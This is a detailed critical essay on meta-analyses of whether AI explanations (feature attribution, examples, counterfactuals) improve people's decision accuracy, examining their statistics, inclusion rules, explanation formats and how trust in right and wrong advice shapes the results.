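The middle row contains an error. Its 95% interval includes zero, which implies a p-value above 0.05, but Haag gives 0.02 in both his table and his text and calls the effect significant. The interval is centred on the estimate of 0.11, so the p-value is probably the wrong number. There is a second mismatch in the comparison of explained advice with no advice. For experiments with some concerns, the p-value is below 0.001 in the table but 0.06 in the text, and the interval (−0.08 to 0.81) fits 0.06 much better. Neither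 error changes the estimates, but if the intervals are right, only the high-risk experiments show an explanation effect clearly different from zero.

The three groups differ by more than chance would usually produce (p = 0.02), and Haag describes a clear trend in which the effect grows with the risk of bias. The lower part of that trend is weak, because the low-risk and some-concerns estimates differ by 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.08. In Haag's workshop version, the low-risk estimate was the higher of the two (0.07 versus −0.02), and the high-risk estimate was again much higher than both, at 0.38. The two versions share experiments, so their agreement about the high-risk group is not independent confirmation.

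Four experiments are too few to show that poor methods caused the larger effect. They supply nine of the 68 estimates and may differ from the other experiments in their tasks or explanations as well as their methods. In the comparison with unaided people, however, the effect was larger in low-risk experiments (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37).

Excluding the high-risk experiments lowers the average effect to 0.07 and raises its p-value to 0.06. The estimate drops by only about half a standard error, but it is no longer statistically significant, and the 2026 conclusion depends on that significance. The low-risk experiments alone give an average of 0.05, or about 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of accuracy when converted using the standard deviations in the 2022 data.

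Even that figure may be slightly too high. Haag departed from the RoB 2 algorithm by rating an experiment as low risk if its only fault was that no study protocol had been published in advance. He did so because few researchers in this field register their plans. But a registered plan prevents researchers from choosing outcomes or exclusions after seeing the data, and many of the low-risk experiments may lack that protection.

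### What the other checks can rule out

The average stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 whichever result was left out, so no single result produced it. With 68 estimates this was almost bound to happen, because a typical estimate carries about 1.5% of the weight, and removing it shifts the average by 0.01 only if it lies about 0.7 away from the rest. The check also cannot detect a problem shared by several experiments. For instance, one research team ran three experiments in which people judged whether mushrooms were edible, and all three found that explanations helped. If something about the mushroom task exaggerates the benefit, removing one result at a time leaves most of the exaggeration in place.

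Haag next removed the five estimates furthest from his model's predictions, all more than two standard errors away. The average rose slightly, to 0.10, so outliers were not inflating it. I² fell from 50% to 15%, and he concludes that a few unusual conditions cause most of the variation. The five estimates do account for most of the measured variation, but removing the most extreme results makes any set of results look more consistent and narrows the confidence interval. In a pool of this size, about three estimates would lie that far out by chance. He identifies no mistakes in the five and thinks they probably reflect differences in context. They could come from settings where explanations really do help or harm a great deal, which would make them among the most informative results in the pool.

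Selective publication is a further worry. It would tend to give the small experiments in the pool larger effects than the large ones. Egger's test checks for this pattern by estimating how much the effect increases with the standard error. A value near zero means small and large experiments have similar effects. Haag obtained 0.27, with an interval from −0.54 to 1.07 (p = 0.52), and concluded that selective publication is unlikely to have biased his results.

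The interval is too wide to support that conclusion. In an experiment with a standard error of 0.2, a value of 0.27 would mean an exaggeration of about 0.05, and a value of 1.07 would mean about 0.21, more than twice the average effect. The test therefore found no sign of selective publication but could easily have missed enough of it to account for the whole average. It also cannot detect selection that affects large and small experiments alike, such as trying several explanation formats and reporting only the best one. It is somewhat reassuring that researchers in this field can publish disappointing results. For example, the article on the toxic-comments experiment has the words "don't help" in its title.

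### When a confidence score counts as an explanation

How a review treats confidence scores changes the comparison more directly than any other coding choice, because it determines which groups count as receiving explanations and which count as the baseline. Schemmer and colleagues count confidence scores as explanations, while Haag allows them in the baseline.

| Comparison | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
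|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds: confidence score against bare prediction | Included (0.02) | Not in the pool |
| Income: confidence score against bare prediction | Included (−0.03) | Not in the pool |
| Income: feature attribution against bare prediction | Included (−0.49) | Included |
| Beer and book reviews: highlighted words against confidence score | Left out, since both groups count as explained | Included |
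| Mushrooms at an art festival: highlighted image regions against confidence score | Published after the search | Included |

The published figures can be used to test the first definition. Removing the two confidence-score comparisons and pooling the rest by the same method raises the 2022 average from 0.07 to 0.11 (−0.20 to 0.41) and I² from 57% to 66%. One of the two, the dog-breed comparison, had 312 people and showed almost no effect, so including it pulled the average toward zero and made the results look more consistent than they are for explanations that give reasons. The change in the average is small compared with its uncertainty.

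Haag's definition includes the beer and book reviews. The six comparisons of AI-generated highlighting with a confidence score have effects between roughly −0.2 and 0.25, averaging about zero, calculated from the means and standard deviations that Schemmer and colleagues list. No group saw a prediction alone, so it is unknown whether the highlighting would have added anything to one.

The right baseline depends on the system an organisation already has. If its staff see only the AI's answer, the 2022 baseline is the right one. If they also see a confidence percentage, they need to know how much an explanation would add to it, which only experiments like the beer-review one can measure. Haag mixes the two baselines to have enough data, so his 0.09 is not an exact estimate of the effect in either case.

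In his appendix, he describes the control group of an experiment on fake hotel reviews as seeing predictions "with explanations". This may be a mistake for "without", but if it isn't, the experiment compares one style of explanation with others and cannot show what explanations add.

### Several results from one experiment

The 68 pooled estimates are not all independent. According to the list in Haag's appendix, they come from the 29 experiments that had a control group given AI advice without explanations. An experiment that tests four kinds of explanation against one control group contributes four estimates. If the people in that control group happen to be unusually poor at the task, all four kinds of explanation will look better than they are.

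Both meta-analyses divide the control group among the comparisons, which avoids counting the same participants more than once. But a random-effects model also treats each estimate as coming from a new setting, and three versions of highlighting tested on the same comments with the same AI are not really three settings. In the 2022 pool, the three toxic-comment comparisons each have 11% of the weight, so one experiment has a third of the total. If they were merged into a single comparison, it would have about 18%, and the average effect would rise from 0.07 to just under 0.10.

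The calculation for the larger pool is only rough, because it requires an assumption about how similar the results within an experiment are. In the extreme case, where different explanations within an experiment have the same true effect and all the real variation lies between experiments, the standard error of the average grows from 0.038 to about 0.049, and the confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.19. If only half of the real variation lies between experiments, the lower end of the interval is almost exactly zero. The truth is probably between complete independence and the extreme case, since explanations within one experiment can differ considerably, as the two kinds in the insulin experiment did. The published lower limit is only 0.01, so even a modest correction would bring it to about zero.

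Three methods handle this duplication better. Higgins, Eldridge and Li (2024), in *Including variants on randomized trials*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, describe combining the groups of an experiment into a single comparison, which removes the duplication but also hides any difference between formats. They add that a network meta-analysis, which estimates the effects of many treatments together, handles such experiments properly. The third method is a three-level model of the kind Vaccaro and colleagues use. It estimates separately how much effects vary between experiments and within them, so four similar results from one experiment count for little more than one. None of these methods would connect the three mushroom experiments, which appeared in separate articles, unless the analyst also grouped results by research team or task.

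### What the inclusion rules leave out

Haag's average covers only experiments that compared separate groups of participants, used tasks with right or wrong answers, and showed the explanation during the task. These restrictions are reasonable, but each excludes situations in which explanations might work differently.

Including only experiments with separate groups keeps practice effects out of the average and so probably prevents an overestimate. It also excludes many experiments with professionals, who are scarce and often serve as their own comparison group. Schemmer and colleagues note that all their data come from participants recruited online. The 2026 pool is a little broader and includes one experiment on neurological diagnosis with medical participants, in which explanations did not consistently improve accuracy. It is hard to guess whether the average is too high or too low for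 experts, who can notice more easily than laypeople that an explanation makes no medical sense but may also need it less.

Both meta-analyses leave out numerical estimates, such as the price of a house. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues, who studied synergy, included such estimates in their 74 studies. The omission matters because people can follow numerical advice partway. Someone who thinks a house is worth $300,000 and sees an AI estimate of $400,000 can settle on $360,000, and an explanation might help them decide how far to move. With a yes-or-no question, a small shift of opinion often leaves the recorded answer unchanged. The averages in the two meta-analyses could therefore understate the effect of explanations on numerical estimates. Haag cites his own earlier experiment on numerical estimation as evidence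 that explanations can reduce bias from a misleading starting value, but the rules of his meta-analysis exclude it.

Measuring only accuracy can hide an effect, even in the experiments that qualify. Schemmer and colleagues report that highlighting left accuracy almost unchanged in the toxic-comments experiment, but people with explanations tended to miss more toxic comments and flag fewer harmless ones. Both changes matter to a content moderator, but they nearly cancel out in the total. Missing a tumour is a worse mistake than ordering an unnecessary scan, and average accuracy cannot show whether explanations shift people from one mistake to the other.

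Haag also selected which results to use within some experiments to keep them comparable. In two experiments with deliberately random explanations, he used only the genuine ones, and in one of these he also dropped the least accurate AI. These choices make the pool more representative of systems that work well. In practice, some explanations are misleading and some AI systems are poor, so the average effect could be lower than in the pool.

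He also excluded 19 reports in which people saw explanations only after finishing the task. Such explanations could still teach people how to handle later cases, and his average omits that benefit. Some of the restrictions raise the average and others lower it, and the published data are not enough to calculate their net effect.

### A small average and a wide spread

None of these corrections would turn 0.09 into a large average effect, but explanations could still make a larger difference in some settings.

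The heterogeneity test suggests that the true effect varies between settings. If it were the same in every setting, whether zero or 0.09, the 68 estimates would differ only by chance, and Q, which measures their scatter, would be around 67. Haag found a Q of 133, which chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand such pools. Poor methods do not seem to be the main cause of the extra scatter, since I² is about the same without the high-risk experiments.

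Haag does not state a prediction interval or τ² in his text, but the rough calculation that gave an interval from −0.4 to 0.5 can also be used to estimate how often explanations would do harm. If true effects follow a bell curve around 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.22, explanations lower accuracy in about a third of settings. The benefit is greater than 0.2 in roughly three in ten settings, and the harm is greater than 0.2 in about one in eleven. With the 2022 standard deviations, a harm of that size means losing at least 1 to 2.4 points of accuracy.

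Much of this spread comes from the five extreme estimates. Without them, Q is 73, when chance alone would give about 62 (p = 0.15), and the remaining results are compatible with explanations having the same small benefit in every setting. The rough prediction interval shrinks to between −0.1 and 0.3, and the share of settings in which explanations do harm falls from a third to about one in seven. An organisation's risk in adding explanations therefore depends heavily on whether those five results were flukes or came from conditions its own system might share.

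## Does the format of the explanation make a difference?

Format may be one reason why explanations help in some settings and not in others. A list of influential factors gives people different information from a set of similar cases, and designers can choose which to show. Haag tested whether the effect of explanations differs between feature attribution, examples and counterfactuals. He found no significant difference, but his data are too sparse to rule out a substantial one. Experiments that compare formats on the same task have produced conflicting results about which works best.

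### The pooled comparison

| Format | Experiments | SMD (95% CI) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 24 | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) | below 0.01 |
| Examples | 10 | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) | 0.62 |
| Counterfactuals and rules | 9 | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) | 0.83 |

The numbers for each format come from counting the experiments listed in Haag's appendix. They add up to more than 29 because ten experiments tested two or three formats.

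Only feature attribution has an effect significantly different from zero, but this doesn't show that the other formats are less effective. The p-values compare each format with zero, not with the other formats, and they depend heavily on the amount of data. If examples had the same average effect as attribution, 0.11, but kept their wider interval, that interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.3, and the effect of examples would still not be significant.

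Haag therefore tested directly whether the three averages differed. They varied about as much as they would by chance alone if format made no difference (Q = 1.43, two degrees of freedom, p = 0.49).

This result doesn't show that the formats are equally good. The published intervals allow a rough estimate of each difference, if the three groups of results are treated as independent:

| Comparison | Difference in SMD (rough 95% CI) |
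|---|---|
| Attribution minus examples | 0.04 (−0.18 to 0.26) |
| Attribution minus counterfactuals | 0.13 (−0.12 to 0.38) |
| Examples minus counterfactuals | 0.09 (−0.22 to 0.40) |

Attribution could be better than counterfactuals by as much as 0.38 (about 2 to 4.6 percentage points, using the standard deviations in the 2022 data), or it could be slightly worse. This comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.36, which is four times the average explanation effect. Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance, but his data support only the weaker claim that no one has yet shown a systematic effect.

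The categories are also broad. Three of the nine experiments in the counterfactual group tested rules rather than counterfactuals. One of them is the reoffending experiment, which had the most negative effect in the 2022 pool, so the average of −0.02 may be a poor estimate for counterfactuals. Feature attribution covers coloured words in a hotel review, heatmaps on photographs of mushrooms and bar charts beside a loan application. Differences within that category could be as large as differences between categories.

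Haag found significant differences between formats when he compared explained advice with no advice (p < 0.001). He drew no conclusion about formats from them because the studies of each format used a different mix of AI systems and tasks, which alone could produce the differences.

### Text and tables

The same problem affects a finding by Schemmer and colleagues, who compared types of data rather than explanation formats. The average effect was 0.72 (0.50 to 0.93) over 23 comparisons for tasks based on text, such as judging reviews, and 0.01 (−0.24 to 0.26) over eight comparisons for tasks based on tables of facts about a person. The difference is highly significant (p < 0.0001). They left out images because only two articles used them.

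These figures compare people who received AI advice with explanations to people who had no AI help, so they cannot show that explanations work better for text. They may not show that AI advice works better for text either. In seven of the eight comparisons with tables, people predicted how defendants would behave. The eighth was about income and had an effect of 0.78, slightly above the average for text. Of the 23 text comparisons, 14 come from a single article, which covered beer reviews, book reviews and questions from a law school admission test. The gap between text and tables could therefore be mostly due to the difference between judging reviews and predicting what defendants will do.

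In the eleven comparisons of explained with unexplained advice, the average effect of explanations, using the published weights, is −0.03 for text, 0.08 for tables and 0.20 for images. Text ranks last here, although it ranked well ahead of the others in the comparison with unaided people. This ranking is also unreliable, because the text figure comes entirely from the toxic-comments experiment and the image figure from two experiments.

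### Formats compared on the same task

An experiment can separate format from task by giving different explanations to different people who work on the same cases. Haag's pool contains ten experiments that compared at least two of his three formats, and his appendix summarises what each one found:

| Task | Formats | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects and animals in photographs (two experiments) | Attribution, examples | Examples did better |
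| Judging mushrooms from photographs | Attribution, examples | Examples did best |
| Spotting anti-Asian hate speech in tweets | Attribution, counterfactuals | Attribution did better |
| Predicting reoffending and forest cover (two experiments) | Attribution, examples, counterfactuals | Attribution did best |
| Predicting loan repayment | Attribution, counterfactuals | No significant difference |
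| Diagnosing neurological disorders (two experiments) | Attribution, examples, counterfactuals | No consistent benefit from any |
| Choosing insulin doses | Examples, rules | No significant difference |

No format wins throughout. Haag did not pool these ten experiments separately, which would have given a cleaner comparison than his subgroups.

Comparing formats by their separate effect sizes can be misleading, as the insulin experiment illustrates. In *Evaluating XAI*, Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose insulin doses for patients with diabetes. One group saw the rule behind the AI's recommendation, another saw examples of comparable past situations, and a third saw only the recommendation. Each group had about 15 people. Examples look more than twice as effective as rules when the SMD for each is calculated against unexplained advice.

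But accuracy differed by only 3 points between the group given examples and the group given rules. The SMDs make this gap look larger, partly because scores varied less in the group given examples. Comparing the two groups directly gives an SMD of 0.39, with a confidence interval from −0.33 to 1.11. An experiment would need about 100 people per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

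In their experiment on fat in food, Buçinca and colleagues also compared examples with a more explicit format, lists of ingredients. The examples were four other plates that the AI treated as similar to the one in question, and participants had to work out which ingredients mattered. The lists gave the main ingredients that the AI had recognised, and Schemmer and colleagues classify this format as a rule. The people with explanations saw examples in one block of questions and ingredient lists in the other, so the six-point gain over unexplained advice combines both formats. Participants were better at noticing when the AI was wrong if they saw examples, but they preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more.

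Formats can also differ in how much they show. In *Feature-based explanations don't help people detect misclassifications of online toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) varied how much of a comment they highlighted. Full highlighting marked everything a neural network treated as toxic, and partial highlighting marked only the most toxic passage. Keyword highlighting marked single words that a simpler model associated with toxicity regardless of context. None of the versions changed accuracy by as much as one point.

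The best and worst versions differ by 0.8 points, with a rough confidence interval from −1.9 to 3.5, so a large difference is unlikely. The small difference may be due more to the task than to the formats. Unaided people scored only 54.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and no version could help much if people could not tell which highlighted words were toxic. The researchers suspected that people focused on the highlighted text and neglected the rest of the comment.

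Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, kept the type of explanation the same and changed what people could do with it. One group got static explanations, which coloured the features that had contributed to the prediction. Another got interactive explanations, which also let people alter the case and see how the prediction and the colours changed. A third group got a mixture of the two. The table gives the percentages of correct answers that Schemmer and colleagues list. Each group that received explanations had 216 people.

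| Task | Unaided | Static | Mixed | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | 60.0 | 58.6 | 56.9 | 59.4 |
| Whether a defendant will break the terms of pretrial release | 60.9 | 61.5 | 62.0 | 60.7 |
| A person's profession, from a short biography | 63.5 | 73.4 | 72.8 | 72.4 |

Averaged over the three tasks, people with interactive explanations scored 0.3 points lower than people with static ones, with a rough interval from −2.0 to 1.3. This estimate is much more precise than the one from the insulin experiment, and it makes a large advantage for interactive explanations unlikely. The task mattered far more than the format. Assisted people beat unaided ones by 9 to 10 points on professions and by about 1 point at most on defendants. No group received predictions without explanations, so we cannot tell whether either kind of explanation improved accuracy beyond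 the prediction alone.

In the two tasks about defendants, participants rated the interactive explanations as more useful but did no better with them. Liu and colleagues warn that such explanations may reinforce people's existing biases. Someone who expects age to matter, for instance, can keep adjusting the age until the prediction changes.

### Comparisons from 2025

More recent experiments have paid more attention to counterfactuals. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) tested four explanation formats by asking 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. They divided the participants into six groups of about 48. One group worked unaided, and another saw the AI's prediction, confidence and overall accuracy. The other four groups saw the same information plus one format each: examples, feature attribution,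 a rule or counterfactuals.

Feature attribution did not produce the highest accuracy, although the researchers had expected it to. In their statistical model, the coefficient on the log-odds scale was 0.34 for feature attribution (p = 0.035) and 0.39 for counterfactuals (p = 0.015). Neither result met the significance threshold, which they had set at 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. They also compared every pair of groups and found no significant differences in accuracy.

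In their abstract, Cau and Spano nevertheless write that counterfactuals "enhanced overall accuracy". That claim is stronger than the test supports. The coefficients appear to be relative to unaided people, whom the researchers describe as their baseline. If so, someone with a 50% chance of judging a loan correctly without help would have about a 60% chance with counterfactuals and 58% with feature attribution. The difference between the two formats would then be between 1 and 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points in either direction for groups of this size.

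The coefficients in an exploratory analysis imply that the gain came almost entirely from loans on which the AI was wrong. This gives a more specific reason to study counterfactuals further, but the AI was wrong on only three of the eight loans, so the pattern could easily depend on those three.

If the counterfactuals did help, the reason was probably their content rather than their layout. The counterfactuals and the examples both appeared as three rows in a table, with highlighting wherever a value differed from the current application, but the examples had no measurable effect. A counterfactual shows a change that would reverse the prediction, while an example is a real applicant who may differ from the current one in ways that have no bearing on the decision.

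Cau and Spano cite a second experiment with a similar result. According to their summary, Chae, Lee, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *The role of explanation styles and perceived accuracy on decision making in predictive process monitoring*, found that counterfactuals improved performance on a task concerning forecasts of how business processes will unfold, but were harder to understand and left people less satisfied. Two experiments do not overturn the pooled average of −0.02, which comes from a wider range of tasks, but they are a reason not to dismiss counterfactuals.

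The results of these experiments are more consistent on people's opinions of formats than on accuracy. In the food experiment, participants preferred the ingredient lists, although examples were better at exposing the AI's mistakes. People thought interactive explanations were more useful but gained nothing from them. In the loan experiment, people found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attribution but did at least as well with them. A company that chooses a format by asking users which one they like could therefore easily choose one that doesn't improve users' decisions.

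### Does the format have to match the task?

Haag suggests that the best format depends on the task. He draws on *cognitive fit theory*, which Vessey (1991) developed in an analysis of research on graphs and tables. For example, a table is usually better for finding an exact figure, and a graph for spotting a trend. According to the theory, people solve a problem by forming a mental representation of it from both the task and the way the information is presented. If the two don't match, people have to convert the information into a usable form, which takes effort and can lead to mistakes.

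Under this theory, an explanation format can help with one task and hinder another, so its average effect over many tasks can be close to zero. A counterfactual, for example, is useful to someone who wants to know how to change the outcome, but someone who only has to judge whether the prediction is right must first work out what the counterfactual implies about the case, such as whether the case is a close call.

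Haag's subgroup results are compatible with this theory, but they would look much the same if format hardly mattered for any task. If the fit between format and task matters a great deal, the effects should vary widely, with each format helping a lot on some tasks and doing a lot of harm on others. Haag's full set of results does vary, but most of the variation disappears when he removes the five most extreme results. Strong effects of fit would therefore have to be limited to a few settings, unless most of the tasks in the pool require similar things of people. The tasks may be this similar, since people choose between fixed answers in all of them.

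Haag's other evidence comes from earlier experiments, which he interprets using the theory. In *Impact of explainable AI on cognitive load*, Herm (2023) found that people classifying medical images did better and reported less mental effort with explanations of why the AI had given its answer than with explanations of how the model works or what would change its output. Haag sees this as an effect of good fit. The highlighting in the toxic-comments experiment also explained why the AI had given its answer, but it did not help, which Haag attributes to the demands of rapid classification. But both tasks are classification, and he gives no rule that would have predicted that such explanations would help in only the first.

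The results of the ten experiments in the table above are just as easy to explain afterwards. Examples did best with photographs, and attribution did best with tweets and with predictions about defendants and forests. A supporter of the theory could say that people can compare photographs at a glance but have to read several written cases line by line. If the results had been reversed, the same person could have said that highlighting directs the eye to the right part of a photograph, while similar past cases are just what people need to judge a defendant. Haag did not rate how well each explanation fitted its task, so his meta-analysis cannot show whether the theory is correct or just flexible enough to fit either result.

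Cau and Spano came closer to a real test because they made their prediction in advance. They expected attribution to suit loan applications because it shows the important factors at a glance, whereas a table of similar applications would give people much more to read. This is essentially an argument about fit, although they did not present it as a test of the theory. The predicted advantage did not appear, but their groups were too small for this result to count heavily against the theory.

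A proper test would compare at least two formats on at least two tasks, with a separate group of people using each format on each task. Before collecting data, the researchers would have to state which format fits which task and why. The theory predicts that one format will lead to better decisions on the first task and the other on the second. If the same format did better on both tasks, or the formats did equally well on both, the prediction would have failed. The researchers should also measure mental effort, because the theory holds that a good fit improves decisions by making the information easier to use. If people made better decisions with a format they found harder to process, the theory would not account for the improvement.

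Such an experiment would need about 800 people, split into four equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the reversal if the better-fitting format raised accuracy by 0.2 standard deviations on each task. If it raised accuracy by only 0.1 standard deviations, which is close to the average effect of adding any explanation, the experiment would need more than 3,000 people.

An easier test could use existing experiments. People who have not seen the results could rate how well each explanation in Haag's pool fits its task, and a meta-analyst could then check whether the ratings predict the effects. Haag offers his dataset on request. With only 29 experiments, several of them on the same few tasks, the test could detect only a strong relationship, but it would at least require someone to define good fit before looking at the results.

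## Why do explanations help some decisions and harm others?

An explanation changes accuracy mainly by changing how often people follow the AI's advice. Following it more often helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong, so an explanation that only makes people trust the AI more can improve decisions with one system and worsen them with another. Overall accuracy combines the two effects, but a few research teams have looked separately at how people respond to correct and incorrect advice. Their results vary considerably by task.

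### What extra trust does to accuracy

Take a task with two possible answers and an AI that is right with probability p. People follow its correct advice at rate c and its wrong advice at rate w. They get a case right if the AI is right and they follow it, or if the AI is wrong and they reject it, because with two options rejecting the wrong answer means choosing the right one. So

accuracy = pc + (1 − p)(1 − w)

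If an explanation changes c by Δc and w by Δw, it changes accuracy by

explanation effect = pΔc − (1 − p)Δw

In an invented example, an explanation raises c from 85% to 90% and w from 50% to 60%:

| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained advice | 85% | 50% | 78% | 71% |
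| Explained advice | 90% | 60% | 80% | 70% |

In this example, an explanation raises people's accuracy by 5 percentage points when the AI is right (Δc) and lowers it by 10 when the AI is wrong (Δw). If the AI is right 80% of the time, people gain 4 points overall from the cases it gets right (0.8 × 5) and lose 2 from the cases it gets wrong (0.2 × 10). If it is right 60% of the time, they gain 3 and lose 4. The gain and loss cancel out when the AI's accuracy, p, equals Δw ÷ (Δc + Δw), which is two thirds here.

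An explanation can raise accuracy even if it increases *overreliance* (following wrong advice), which many researchers treat as the main danger of explanations. If it raises the chances that people accept right advice (c) and wrong advice (w) by the same amount Δ, accuracy changes by (2p − 1)Δ, where p is the AI's own accuracy. This change is positive for any AI that is right more than half the time. If an AI is right 75% of the time and an explanation makes people 2 points more likely to accept its advice, accuracy rises by 1 point, about as much as the pooled average. The small gain in the meta-analyses could therefore come entirely from explanations making people slightly more trusting, without helping them tell good advice from bad.

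The formula holds c and w fixed while p changes, although people usually become more careful with an AI they keep seeing fail. It also counts people as following advice whenever their answer matches the AI's, even if they would have given that answer anyway.

### Reviews and law school questions

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) is the source of the experiments on beer and book reviews in both meta-analyses. It also tested people on law school admission questions. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each review task and on 65% of the 20 admission questions, which had four options each. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. Each group had around 100 people.

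The comparison group saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. Other groups also saw highlighted words or, for the admission questions, a short written argument. None of the explanations significantly changed overall accuracy.

Bansal and colleagues found that, on beer reviews and admission questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. An earlier pilot with 150 people and a simpler AI had shown the same pattern on beer reviews. The researchers concluded that explanations make people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it is correct.

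Book reviews do not fit that conclusion. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than the comparison group. The researchers suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on books were easy to spot, so participants may have learned to rely on it less. But the AI made only eight mistakes in 50 reviews, so even a gain of 5 percentage points on those reviews would raise overall accuracy by only 0.8 points.

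Explanations had little room to help on the beer reviews because people already scored 89% with confidence scores alone. To reach 89% with an AI that is right 84% of the time, people must follow at least 87% of its correct advice, even if they catch every one of its mistakes. The AI's accuracy also protected them from large losses, because the rate at which they followed wrong advice would have to rise more than five times as much as the rate for correct advice before overall accuracy fell.

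Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce overreliance with adaptive explanations. People always saw the words in a review that supported the AI's answer, and when the AI was less confident, they also saw words that supported the opposite answer. People agreed with the AI less often on the reviews it was less confident about, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

The formula gives a likely reason. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25 uncertain reviews (72%). If the extra highlighting makes people 10 points less likely to agree with the AI on all of them, whether it is right or wrong, accuracy on those reviews falls by 4.4 points. Making people more doubtful improves accuracy only if they mainly doubt the wrong advice.

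Better explanations also failed to solve the problem. People did no better on either kind of review when one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand than when the AI chose them.

### Income and reoffending

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) ran the two experiments with rules in the 2022 pool, one on income and one on reoffending, and reported them in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* They assigned 300 people to six groups of 50, and each person judged 50 cases. The AI was right on about 84% of the income cases and 69% of the reoffending cases.

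People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, especially on income, so they had some ability to recognise bad advice. The rules did not measurably change that ability, nor did they significantly change how often people followed the AI overall (p = 0.62). Alufaisan and colleagues plot the follow rates only for explained and unexplained advice combined, so c and w cannot be calculated for each.

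Accuracy was higher with rules on the income task but lower with them on the reoffending task, though neither difference was significant. A general increase in trust cannot explain this pattern, because the AI was right more than half the time on both tasks, so more trust should have raised accuracy on both. People may have reacted differently to the rules on the two tasks, or the differences may be due to chance.

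The experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues was too small to reliably detect anything but a fairly large effect, although they write that low statistical power does not explain the lack of an effect. With 50 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an SMD of about 0.56, six times the pooled average.

Many people in the study may hardly have used the advice. When asked about their strategy, 80 of the 200 people who received advice said they had relied on the facts of the case and did not mention the AI. More people mentioned using the AI if its advice came with a rule (34 of 100, against 21 of 100 without one), but they did not take meaningfully longer over their decisions. Those who mentioned the AI were about as accurate as those who did not.

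### Choosing job applicants

In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (2024), Cecil, Lermer and colleagues asked people to act as recruiters for a car company. Participants read 16 two-page CVs and decided whether each applicant met the criteria for head of quality management. Half of the applicants did. The AI's advice was right for 75% of the CVs, and the researchers randomized which CVs came with wrong advice.

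Three of the researchers' five experiments tested explanations, mostly on students. Two used heatmaps that coloured the words the AI treated as important, one with a limit of 60 seconds per CV and the other with no limit. The third showed a bar for each criterion, green if the applicant met it fully and red if not. The researchers designed the bars to expose the AI's mistakes. If the AI calls an applicant unsuitable but all the bars are green, the contradiction is obvious.

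The follow rates below are for a typical participant and CV, calculated from the published regression coefficients. The overall scores are the published averages. In each cell, the number before the arrow is for unexplained advice and the number after it is for explained advice.

| Explanation | People with advice | Correct advice followed, % | Wrong advice followed, % | Overall accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
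| Heatmap, 60 seconds per CV | 214 | 81 → 80 | 41 → 35 | 73.7 → 74.4 |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 95 | 77 → 80 | 33 → 40 | 72.8 → 73.6 |
| Bars for each criterion | 208 | 78 → 80 | 36 → 35 | 72.6 → 74.3 |

Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.7 points in all three experiments, close to the pooled average, but none of the explanations had a significant effect. The gains seem to have different causes. People who saw heatmaps followed wrong advice less often when they had a time limit, but followed both right and wrong advice more often without one, as people did on the beer reviews. This difference may well be due to chance, since only the time limit had changed and the experiment without it was small.

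The article's title makes a stronger claim than its data support. In the experiment with the time limit, the confidence interval runs from people following wrong advice about 12 points less often with explanations to about 2 points more often. The researchers did not show that explanations reduce overreliance, but a useful reduction is still possible.

An explanation can do little if the advice has little influence. In the same experiment, people without advice got 70.6% of the CVs right. People with advice got 78.4% right when the advice was correct and 61.1% when it was wrong. So the advice changed the result in a net 8 to 10 or so of every 100 decisions, and an explanation could affect accuracy only by strengthening or weakening that influence.

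When the AI was wrong, people who saw the bars were more confident in their own decisions than people who saw only the advice, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The bars made almost no difference to confidence when the AI was right.

### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person decide well only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer. A person can understand that the AI relied on a defendant's age and still not know whether it is right about that defendant.

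Fok and Weld's main example is a maze in which someone must decide whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit. If an AI only answers "yes", the person must trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which takes much less time than finding a path. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. In the formula, such an explanation can raise c and lower w at once.

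Explanations in the same format can let people check one answer but not another. Fok and Weld illustrate this with highlighted text. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the AI highlights a sentence in a trusted source that names Ulm, that sentence is enough to verify the answer. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the praise in its opening lines, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible.

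An explanation might also help by revealing that the AI reasoned badly, for instance if it diagnosed lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this rarely works. An AI often makes mistakes for reasons that look sensible. It can also be right for a bad reason, and the explanation may then lead a person to reject a correct answer.

They support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In five of them, the explanations let people verify the answer: one on mazes, two on factual questions and two on multiple-choice questions. In all five, people with explained advice outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone. In 21 of the 24 results where explanations did not allow verification, people with explained advice failed to outperform at least one of the two. In the other three, they outperformed both, but they also did so when shown only the AI's answer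 and confidence.

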